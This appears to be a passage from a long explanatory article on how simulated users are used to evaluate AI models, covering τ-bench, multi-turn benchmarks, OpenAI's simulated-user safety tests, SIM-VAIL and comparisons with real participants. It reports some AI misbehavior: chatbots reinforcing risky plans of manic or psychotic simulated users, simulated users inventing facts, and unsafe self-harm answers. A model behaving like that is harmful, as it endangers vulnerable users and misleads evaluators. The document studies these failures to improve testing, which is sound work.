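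Laban and colleagues believe their test understates the problem in real use, because their simulated user always supplies all the information eventually and the target model gets credit for its best attempt. But they concede that splitting the information into such small pieces is unrealistic and may be adversarial. A real user might give more detail at the start or object to a wrong answer, and either could help the model. Larger pieces alone didn't prevent the drop in performance. When the researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 31 tasks, the drop appeared even with the information split into two pieces. It is uncertain whether real users would see a larger or a smaller drop.

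Several 2026 studies followed up on the result but disagree about its cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, and reduced the drop with a method that targets this gap. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on question answering. When the models could look up documents, aptitude held steady and unreliability rose, as in the original study. Without documents, aptitude fell and unreliability stayed the same. How much of the drop comes from lower aptitude and how much from unreliability therefore depends on the task.

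Training also seems to reduce the drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026) largely closed the gap in five models by training them on their own single-message behavior, though it notes that the original test has only about 100 tasks per type. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) trained models on automatically split mathematics problems. A model trained on this format may do well on the benchmark without getting better at conversations in which users behave differently. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* extends the test to users who revise their requests as well as reveal them gradually.

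Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with more recent models. They took scenarios that a model had consistently failed in conversation and put all the user's facts and the final request into one message. Models then passed 81% of the cases that required tracking changing constraints, but only 34% of those in which a plan grows too large. Merging the messages can also make a case harder, as it turned 45% of consistent passes into failures in the growing-plan category.

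### A user that follows rules

A rule-governed user can do more than choose the next fact. In TurnFlow, Chen and colleagues divide the simulated user's work into three steps, and only the first and third use a language model:

1. **Read.** A language model examines the target model's last answer. It lists the questions the answer asks, the requirements it meets or misses, and anything that violates the scenario.
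2. **Decide.** Ordinary code goes through a fixed order of priorities and picks the user's action and the facts to include. The actions include correcting an error, supplying information, pointing out a contradiction, adding pressure on a constraint and closing a topic.
3. **Word.** A language model writes the message in the style of the scenario's user.

Each scenario also contains a sequence of aims leading up to the final request. The user can react along the way, but the conversation should still reach the point the benchmark is meant to test.

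The hotel example can show a simplified version of these rules. The user's hidden facts are Lisbon, Friday night and a limit of 120 euros, and the current aim is to choose from a list of hotels. The target model asks about the budget instead of offering a list. The first step records one question about price, no hotels and no errors. The code finds no error to correct, so it checks whether the model has asked for a fact that the user has. The model has asked for the price limit, so the code chooses "supply information: no more than 120 euros". The last step might produce "I can't go over 120." The user picks a hotel only after the model has offered some.

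Another model might ask what price range would suit the user. The wording differs, but the rules select the same action and the same fact. Chen and colleagues intend this as a form of fairness, since answers with the same effect on the task should lead to the same user action.

The example can still go wrong in two places. If the third step produces "around 120, ideally", it turns a limit into a preference, and a hotel at 125 euros might count as correct. If the model asks whether the user will arrive by car, the scenario doesn't contain the answer. The designer needs a default reply, such as "it doesn't matter", which is harmless for parking but could be absurd for a question about wheelchair access.

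TurnFlow and EvolIF both track a state. EvolIF's state contains only the user's requirements and changes at random, so two models receive the same messages for as long as both conversations last. TurnFlow also takes into account what the target model has asked, handled or missed, so two models share the scenario and the rules but may receive different messages.

### How well the rules keep the test intact

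Chen and colleagues compared their simulated user with two simpler designs on 40 scenarios, using the same language model to play the user in all three. In one simpler design, the language model received the whole scenario and decided what to say. In the other, each turn's action and facts were assigned in advance, and the language model only worded them. A conversation passed a manual check if the simulated user made the intended final request, revealed all the essential facts, and neither contradicted the scenario nor gave away the solution.

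The rule-governed user passed in 35 of 40 conversations, the user with preassigned actions in 14 and the freely prompted user in 3. In one scenario, the user has to take a live call at 4:30 but leaves the office at 4:15, and the model should detect the conflict when it plans the week. The freely prompted user never asked for the plan. The user with preassigned actions asked for it but left out the departure time, so the model had no conflict to detect.

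The differences are too large to be chance, but the check favors the method it was meant to test. It measures whether users carried out the scenario, not whether they behaved like real people, who also forget details and end conversations early. The five failures in 40 are also a concern for the benchmark itself. With a sample this small, the true share of conversations that don't test what was intended could be from about 5% to 26%.

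Laban and colleagues' much simpler simulated user made fewer errors, probably because its task was easier. It only has to reveal every piece of information, in any order. In a TurnFlow scenario, order matters because the final request is a fair test only if the user has already revealed the conflicting facts and hasn't resolved the conflict.

In a separate check, three annotators gave the rule-governed user's messages an average of 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and marked 5.8% of turns as template-like. They didn't rate messages from real users for comparison, so these scores don't show whether people would have written such messages. Chen and colleagues say that the simulated user doesn't cover the full range of noisy, emotional or inconsistent behavior.

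They also tested how much the results depend on the language model that simulates the user. On 100 scenarios, they kept the rules and replaced the original Google model with a small OpenAI model or a DeepSeek model. The four target models stayed in the same order, and the largest change in pass rate was GPT-5.5's fall from 38% to 34%.

This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one company's model playing the user, but it doesn't show that individual verdicts were stable, since changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass cancel out in a pass rate. The rules also stayed the same throughout, and a user who let small errors pass, or who raised a contradiction at once instead of supplying information first, might change the scores more than a different language model would.

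## How a simulated user conducts the conversation

A simulated user has to follow its instructions while responding to answers that nobody could foresee when the instructions were written. If it fails, the target model gets a different test from the intended one, and the score may not show this.

### One run of a τ-bench task

In one retail task from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4 plays a customer named Yusuf Rossi, and GPT-4o, the target model, acts as the shop's agent. GPT-4's hidden instruction contains Rossi's zip code and order number. He wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB (colored) lighting, he will take one without a backlight. He also wants everything handled in one go.

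The agent has a rulebook and 15 tools, most of which read or change a database of customers, products and orders. The rules tell it to identify the customer and to get a "yes" before any change. It can use the exchange tool only once per order, so it must collect all the items first. The simulated customer receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The run goes as follows:

1. The customer asks about "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for an email address. The instruction doesn't contain one, so the customer declines and offers a name and zip code instead.
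2. The agent finds the account and asks which items the customer wants to exchange. The customer describes only the keyboard.
3. The agent checks the stock. The preferred keyboard is unavailable, so it offers one with a white backlight and one with none. The customer picks the one with none, as instructed.
4. The customer confirms, and the agent exchanges the keyboard. The order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".
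5. The customer now brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one and tries to exchange it, but the tool returns an error because the order no longer counts as delivered. The agent transfers the customer to a human.

A τ-bench conversation normally ends when the simulated user writes a stop marker, and the agent can take at most 30 actions. A program then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In this example, the correct action was a single exchange of both items, so the agent fails. In some tasks, the agent's messages must also contain certain information, such as the size of a refund. The score is 1 if the agent meets every condition and 0 otherwise.

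This check allows the wording to vary but requires each instruction to have only one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and looked for ambiguities in the tasks it rarely or never solved. An agent can also break some rules and still pass, for example by making the right change without asking for confirmation.

Yao and colleagues reasonably blame the agent for the failure in Rossi's run, since the customer had mentioned a couple of exchanges and the rules said to collect all the items first. But if the customer had named both items in step two, the agent would probably have exchanged them together and passed. The simulated user's replies are partly random, so the same agent could get an easier conversation on the next run.

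### A user who can act

The simulated customer in τ-bench can only talk, but technical support often requires customers to do something themselves, such as restart a phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a telecom domain in which the simulated user has a simulated phone and 30 tools for checking and changing its settings. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and neither can use the other's tools.

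Suppose the customer has no mobile data and the agent asks whether airplane mode is on. The simulated user calls a tool to check, reports the result and turns airplane mode off when asked. If roaming is also disabled, the agent can enable it in the company's records, which changes what the phone can do. At the end, a program tests whether the problem is fixed, for example by checking whether the phone has a connection. The researchers built the tasks by combining small faults, each with code that creates it, the actions that fix it and a test for success. This produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

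With these tools, the simulated user can look up the phone's state instead of making it up. To check whether this reduced errors, annotators reviewed conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent.

| Domain | Conversations | Any user error | User error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

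Barres and colleagues credit the tools for telecom's lower error rate. The difference in total errors is too large to be chance, but the difference in serious errors (3 of 50 conversations in telecom and 19 of 150 in the other domains) could be due to chance. The tasks also differ between domains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

The researchers also tested agents without a user, giving them a written summary of the problem and control of the phone. GPT-4.1 passed 34% of telecom tasks with a user and about 18 points more without one. For o4-mini, the gap was 25 points. Barres and colleagues conclude that the agents struggled to guide a user. Some of the gap may come from the simulated user, whose errors made the task impossible in about 6% of the reviewed conversations.

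### How simulated users fail

Some failures by the simulated user make the test easier. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) quotes a simulated telecom customer who opened the conversation with a name and phone number, although the instructions said to wait until the agent asked. This left the agent with less information to gather. A simulated user can also solve the problem for the agent, for instance by turning off airplane mode before the agent suggests it, so the agent may pass without diagnosing it.

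A simulated user can make the test harder by inventing facts. In another τ-bench run, the agent asked a customer named Mei Kovacs for an email address that her instruction didn't contain, and GPT-4 made one up from her user ID. The agent couldn't find the address but asked for her name and zip code instead, so the invention did no harm. GPT-4 had declined to give an address in the same situation when playing Rossi. Inventing facts about the phone's state can do more damage. Jain and Sandhu describe a customer who said a picture message had been sent, although the last check had failed. An agent that believes this may close the case without fixing the fault.

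A simulated user may also fail to pursue its goal. Kovacs was supposed to want a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, but she accepted the agent's unsuitable suggestion without checking its features. Or the user may end the conversation too soon. If Rossi had written the stop marker before mentioning the thermostat, even an excellent agent would probably have failed.

Yao and colleagues point out that real customers also make mistakes and that agents should be able to handle them, which is a good argument for including careless customers in a test. But the database check still requires the outcome in the original instruction, so an agent can fail for doing what the simulated customer asked.

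### Measuring whether the user follows instructions

Jain and Sandhu grade the simulated user separately from the agent. For each of 375 tasks in the τ-bench family, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria, each based on an exact passage in the user's instructions or guidelines. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user. If conversation $i$ has $m$ criteria $c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{im}$, the User Fidelity Score over $N$ conversations is

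$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{c_{ij}\text{ passes}\}$$

The product is 1 only if the user meets every criterion, so a single violation fails the whole conversation. GPT-5.5 was the agent throughout, and only the simulated user changed. The table gives averages over four domains, in percent.

| Simulated user | User followed all instructions | Agent passed |
|---|---|---|
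| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 31B | 84.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 26B | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 61.2 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.9 | 64.4 |

The choice of simulated user changed the same agent's pass rate by up to 15.2 points, or 7.6 points excluding GPT-5.4 mini. Each simulated user attempted each task only once, so some of the remaining variation is chance.

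The simulated user had broken an instruction in 24.4% of the conversations that the agent passed, so a high pass rate doesn't mean that the user behaved as intended. With Qwen3.6 35B as the user, the agent had one of its highest pass rates, even though the user broke an instruction in nearly 40% of conversations.

The simulated user's most common failure was revealing information too early, which changed the agent's pass rate by only about 4 points on average, and not always in the same direction. But in conversations the agent passed, it made about one fewer tool call when the user had revealed too much. Losing sight of the goal, which included stopping too soon, was much rarer, but the agent's pass rate was about 52 points lower when it happened. The user may not have caused all of that gap, because a user may also give up or accept a poor result after the agent has made a mistake.

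The combined score also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a simulated user makes. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria about revealing information too early, Qwen3.6 35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. An evaluator testing how agents gather information might choose a different simulated user than an evaluator who cares only about the final result.

Jain and Sandhu stress that they measure how well a simulated user follows its instructions, not how closely it resembles a person. The two can conflict. Many real customers would start a support call with their name and number, but a simulated user that does so loses its point for that conversation. Testing whether a simulated user behaves like a person requires trials with people on the same tasks.

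The grading has weaknesses too. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them, and only one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. All seven simulated users scored lowest in telecom, whereas Barres and colleagues' annotators found the fewest errors there. The two studies used different models as users and different graders, so it's unclear whether tools make simulated users more reliable in general.

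### OpenAI's move away from fixed dialogues

Until early 2026, OpenAI used fixed dialogues to test how its models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In November 2025, it described the dialogues as typically very long conversations in which past models had already behaved badly. As in Anthropic's prefilling tests, the new model had to recover from mistakes it hadn't made.

Scores on such tests had risen quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model raised the share of acceptable answers from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health.

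OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to the model's answers. OpenAI said these conversations could develop in different directions, as they do with real users, and could reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges. It also considered the new tests more rigorous than its fixed dialogues, some of which had become too easy to show further progress. It describes the simulated users as realistic but adversarial, meaning that they try to draw out bad answers. As with Anthropic's results on sycophancy, the new tests therefore also measure whether a model goes wrong in the first place, which is different from whether it recovers.

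OpenAI has since used the tests for several models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than its predecessors in all three areas. The table shows scores for the faster models that answer most everyday questions in ChatGPT, taken from the March card, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) from May, and the August update to GPT-5.6. Each score is the percentage of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies.

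| Card | Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.1 Instant | 83.2 | 94.5 | 84.5 |
| March | GPT-5.2 Instant | 100.0 | 95.2 | 92.0 |
| March | GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.5 | 99.2 | 91.1 |
| May | GPT-5.3 Instant | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9 | 96.3 | 91.3 |
| August | GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4 | 98.7 | 81.6 |
| August | GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6 | 96.5 | 83.9 |
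| August | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1 | 98.9 | 96.7 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 96.1 | 90.1 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

GPT-5.2 Instant already had a perfect mental health score when OpenAI introduced the tests, so they left little room to measure progress in that area.

Scores from different cards don't form a trend. GPT-5.3 Instant's self-harm score was 92.4% in May and 81.6% in August. In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2 points higher than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, but slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Instant had scored in the May card. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that it uses the latest versions of earlier models.

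The August card also gives some evidence that the new tests can detect differences between models that the fixed ones miss. On the fixed self-harm test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant scored almost the same, at 93.4% and 93.7%. With simulated users, Sol scored 90.1% and the June update 96.7%, so Sol gave unacceptable answers three times as often. OpenAI calls the difference in scores statistically significant.

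However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the new model with real users. Both results could be correct, because the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and may represent situations rare in everyday use. The simulated result could also reflect a quirk of the simulated users. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled challenging requests from real use more safely than Sol, but that doesn't show how Astra would do with the simulated users.

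### One bad answer in twenty

OpenAI graded only the final answer in its fixed tests, but in the new tests it grades every answer and reports the share that comply with its policies.

This catches a model that gives dangerous advice in the middle of a conversation and ends with a good answer. But one violation in twenty answers gives a score of 95%, even though the conversation contains a failure. If conversation $i$ has $n_i$ answers, of which $v_i$ are violations, the two possible scores over $N$ conversations are

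$$\text{compliant answers} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i v_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \text{clean conversations} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{v_i = 0\}$$

Suppose two models each have 100 conversations of 20 answers. The first model gives one bad answer in every conversation, and the second gives 20 bad answers in each of five conversations and none in the rest. Both models give compliant answers 95% of the time, but the first has no conversations free of bad answers and the second has 95. Neither measure alone shows which model is safer, since that also depends on how serious the violations are.

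GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score of 90.1% also doesn't show what share of conversations had no violations. If each conversation had ten answers, a number chosen for illustration, that share could be from 1% to 90%, depending on how the violations were spread across conversations. If the violations were independent, it would be about 35%.

The share of compliant answers also depends on when the simulated user stops. If the only bad answer is the fifth, the model scores 80% if the conversation ends there and 95% if it continues with 15 harmless answers. An evaluator could avoid this by giving every conversation the same length and reporting both scores, along with how serious the violations were.

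### Risk that builds over several turns

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, a test that grades every turn of conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Each simulated user has one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance, agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 resulting user types talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which gave 810 conversations.

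The simulated users ran on Petri, Anthropic's tool for live audits. A conversation lasted at most ten turns and ended earlier if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had committed a violation. Another language model then rated the individual turns and the whole conversation on 13 measures of mental health risk, which three psychiatrists among the researchers had selected.

The researchers checked these ratings by comparing risk scores from two different language models, which had a correlation of 0.9. One of the psychiatrists also evaluated the automated ratings. On conversations selected for clearly high or low risk, the automated judge had a median AUC of 0.98, meaning that it would almost always rate a high-risk conversation above a low-risk one. This is strong evidence that the judge recognizes clear cases, but weaker evidence that it handles borderline ones. The psychiatrist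 was also one of the study's lead researchers, and the check did not cover whether the simulated users behaved like patients.

Concerning behavior was most pronounced with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania and least pronounced with those who had OCD. It also depended on what the user wanted. Users with OCD usually received fairly safe answers, but less safe ones when they sought emotional dependence or permission for something risky. Of the nine chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer, except for Grok, and all nine have since been superseded.

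Risk tended to increase over the conversation, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues explain this as a loop. A manic user describes an exciting plan that leaves little time for sleep, the chatbot responds with enthusiasm, and the user feels encouraged and plans something bigger. Each answer may seem supportive on its own, so a test of single messages would miss the loop. An average over all answers would understate the danger of the later ones, because the early ones are safer.

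The increase may not come entirely from the chatbots. The simulated users were looking for weaknesses, so their later messages may have been harder to answer well. Stopping after a violation also affects the pattern, because those conversations always end on a bad answer. Fixed histories could help separate these causes. An evaluator could give a chatbot the same late message twice, once after its own conversation and once after a history with safer answers. If it responded worse after its own conversation, its earlier answers would be part of the cause.

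## Simulated users compared with real people

In early 2026, two teams tested people and simulated users on the same τ-bench tasks. Each team kept the agent the same and found clear differences in behavior. Other researchers have asked whether unrealistic simulated users can still identify the better model.

### 451 people on τ-bench

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants received the same customer instructions as the simulators. Three people attempted each of 165 airline and retail tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

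They summarized the comparison in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six components. Four concern behavior: communication style ($D_1$), how much information users give and when ($D_2$), how they ask questions and express doubt ($D_3$), and how they react to errors ($D_4$). Each of these is an average over several simple counts, such as the share of messages with at most three words. If a count is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, their agreement is

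$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3%, so the agreement on politeness is 47.6.

The fifth component compares outcomes. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty. In each group $b$, they compared the agent's success rate with the simulator, $\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)$, and with people, $\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks $n_b$ in each group out of $N$ in total:

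$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b) \rvert$$

The last component, $E$, measures how closely a model's ratings of the human conversations match the participants' own ratings in a survey. The index is then

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + E}{6}$$

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest score of the 31 simulators. Its ECE was 0.119, which contributes 88.1 points:

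$$\frac{45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3}{6} = 76.0$$

People don't score 100 either, because they differ from each other. When the researchers compared separate groups of participants, the index was 92.7.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 | 42.3 |
| Information | 86.6 | 97.9 | 11.3 |
| Questions and doubt | 74.5 | 88.0 | 13.5 |
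| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 | 5.9 |
| Outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 | 3.8 |
| Ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 | 23.1 |
| **Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** | **16.7** |

Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap and outcomes for about 4%, so a simulator with a low index can still give accurate success rates. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the simulated user, the index was only 60.3, but the ECE was 0.081, the same as the ECE between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but also a higher ECE, 0.172. The ECE is therefore more useful than the index to an evaluator who needs accurate success rates.

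The Dice formula also exaggerates differences in rare behavior. In a smaller experiment on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did. The formula scores this small difference as zero agreement.

More capable models were not generally better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The index tended to rise with general ability only in the GPT series. All of these models have since been superseded, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

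### Four differences in behavior

The largest difference was in style. 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number.

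Simulators also gave more information than people did, and earlier. UserLM-8B, a small model trained on real users' messages, included 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers or email addresses) per message, compared with 2.6 for people. This makes the agent's work easier, since there is less to ask for and there are fewer fragments to interpret. GPT-4o finished the air purifier conversation in three messages, while the participant needed eight.

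The third difference, in how users express doubt, varied between simulators. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people (7.3%), even when its instructions left no room for doubt. UserLM-8B rarely sounded unsure (3.0%) and used words of certainty ten times as often as people. UserLM-8B's certainty should make its simulated customers easier to serve, but GPT-4o's frequent hedging might not.

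When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, and simulators were more likely to try something else. In one airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the user in the same task, apologized, asked for help finding the right one and moved on to the next request, which gave the agent a way to continue. Overall, GPT-4o used words that proposed an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Zhou and colleagues counted these words in all user messages, not just those that followed an agent's error, so the counts don't show that errors caused the difference.

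### Did the agent do better with simulators?

The agent passed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Its success rate was below 63.6% with the four models trained specifically to imitate people or users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to realistic behavior, since most of the four also scored poorly on the index.

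These rates rely on τ-bench's check of the final database, whose results often differed from the participants' judgments. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. In 33% of those that passed, they thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Neither verdict is clearly right, because a participant may overlook a wrong change to an order, and the check may reject a solution that would satisfy a customer. The comparison between people and simulators is still fair in one respect, because the same check applied to both.

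Asking a language model for the customer's opinion doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than the participants did on most questions about the experience. The gap was largest on whether the agent seemed human, at 1.11 points on a three-option scale. GPT-5.1 rated task success slightly lower than the participants did.

An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of unsure messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and frustration became rarer even though the prompt asked for it. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Listing human habits in the prompt was not enough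 here, but the test covered only one prompt and one model, so it doesn't rule out that other prompts could work.

### Participants in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had published a similar comparison, *Lost in Simulation* (2026), in January. To find out whether simulated users represent some groups better than others, they recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States, they compared White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English with Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and divided both groups by age. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person attempted four tasks.

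The researchers ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user, and grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five. They then picked three tasks from each of the six groups, so the agent's average success rate with the simulated user on these 18 tasks was 50% by design.

With participants in the United States, the agent's average success rate was 45.2%, close to its average with the simulated user. The differences at particular levels were much larger. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never passed with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had passed three times out of five. The ECE over all six levels was 15.1 percentage points.

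Part of the result for the hardest tasks is probably regression to the mean. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will still fail five runs in a row about a third of the time:

$$(1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 0.33$$

Some of the "0%" tasks would therefore have passed in a sixth or seventh run with the same simulated user. This can't explain the result at the 60% level, because the average over all retail tasks was 67.8%, so new runs of the 60% tasks should, if anything, have gone slightly better. The overestimate for those tasks is more convincing, though there were only three of them.

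The table gives the results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group that the study covers in all four countries.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate (%) | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0 | 18.9 |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was, even after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Overall, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of AAVE speakers. Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, but the figure for AAVE speakers comes from only 22 people.

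The simulated user was also a poorer proxy for AAVE speakers, with an ECE of 20.3 compared with 11.7. This partly reflects the difference in success rates, because every group was compared with the same simulated conversations, which had a 50% success rate. A group with a success rate of 39.4% must therefore have an ECE of roughly 10.6 or more, while a group at 50.6% could have an ECE close to zero.

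The cause of the gap is uncertain. Race and dialect coincided completely in the American sample, and the participants reported their everyday dialect, which may differ from how they wrote to the agent. Message length and politeness were almost the same in both groups. The clearest difference was how often the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, which happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with the others.

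Seshadri and colleagues also tried adapting the simulated user. Giving it a name and home city from the relevant country reduced the ECE by 7.9 points for India and raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. Limiting its politeness reduced the ECE by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and raised it by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. After this change, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. With so few tasks and five runs of each, some of these shifts are probably due to chance.

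### Reconciling the two studies

The Carnegie Mellon study suggests that simulated users make agents look better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* suggests that this depends on the task and the person. In that paper, the average success rate with Standard American English speakers was almost identical to the rate with the simulated user.

Several differences in design could account for this. Seshadri and colleagues used a single simulator, whereas the 77.8% at Carnegie Mellon is the highest of 31 results. In Seshadri and colleagues' tasks, the user opened the conversation by giving an email address, so the agent didn't have to ask who the customer was, which is one of the moments when people and simulators differ most. The agents also differed, and GPT-5.2 may benefit more from a cooperative customer than GPT-4o, which made more mistakes of its own.

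The size of the calibration error (ECE) also differs, even for the same simulator. GPT-4o had an ECE of 15.1 points in *Lost in Simulation* and 9.6 in the Carnegie Mellon study, where groups of people differed from each other by 8.1. Noise is a likely reason, because the ECE adds up gaps regardless of direction, so chance variation accumulates instead of cancelling out. Zhou and colleagues used more tasks and judged their difficulty by the average over all simulators, which is much more stable than an average over five runs with one simulator.

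The studies' findings on behavior agree. In *Lost in Simulation*, GPT-4o used polite words in 39.2% of its messages, while people used them in 19.9% of theirs. It also asked questions roughly twice as often as people did. Neither study supports correcting every simulated score by a fixed amount, because the error varied with difficulty in one study and with the choice of simulator in the other.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people to see who was at fault. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the conversations with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. The user was at fault in 62.2% of the conversations with people, for example because of a misunderstanding or a forgotten part of the task. A developer who studies only simulated failures would probably work on the agent's accuracy and miss how it deals with confused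 customers.

### Agreement with human ratings

Simulated users can be useful without behaving exactly like people, as long as they lead to the same judgments about models. SimulatorArena, a benchmark by Dou and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that they can lead to the same judgments. Participants worked with models on mathematics tutoring or document writing and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user with the same models and rated the results by the same criteria. For each task, the researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups, one for every combination of nine models and three difficulty levels or document types, and compared the groups' average human and simulated ratings.

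When the simulated user had a basic prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulated user also received a profile of a real participant. For writing, the best profile covered the person's preferences, writing style and interaction style. For tutoring, it was enough to describe interaction style, including details such as how thoroughly the person answered questions. The profiles also made the messages more realistic. In tutoring, real people averaged 15.5 words per message, compared with 89.5 for the basic simulator and 23.5 for the simulator with a profile.

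Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the automated ratings rather than the simulated users. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. Compared with these figures, simulating the user lowered the correlation only a little for tutoring and more for writing.

There are reasons to read these correlations cautiously. With 27 groups, a result of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers also used the same data to pick the best of several profile designs, which tends to overstate how well the chosen design works. In the writing task, people gave all models similar ratings except for the two weak Phi-3 models, so the correlation may depend heavily on the simulated users rating those two lower. The profiles also came from the same conversations as the human ratings, so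 a profile that describes how someone gave feedback may partly reflect how well the model had done.

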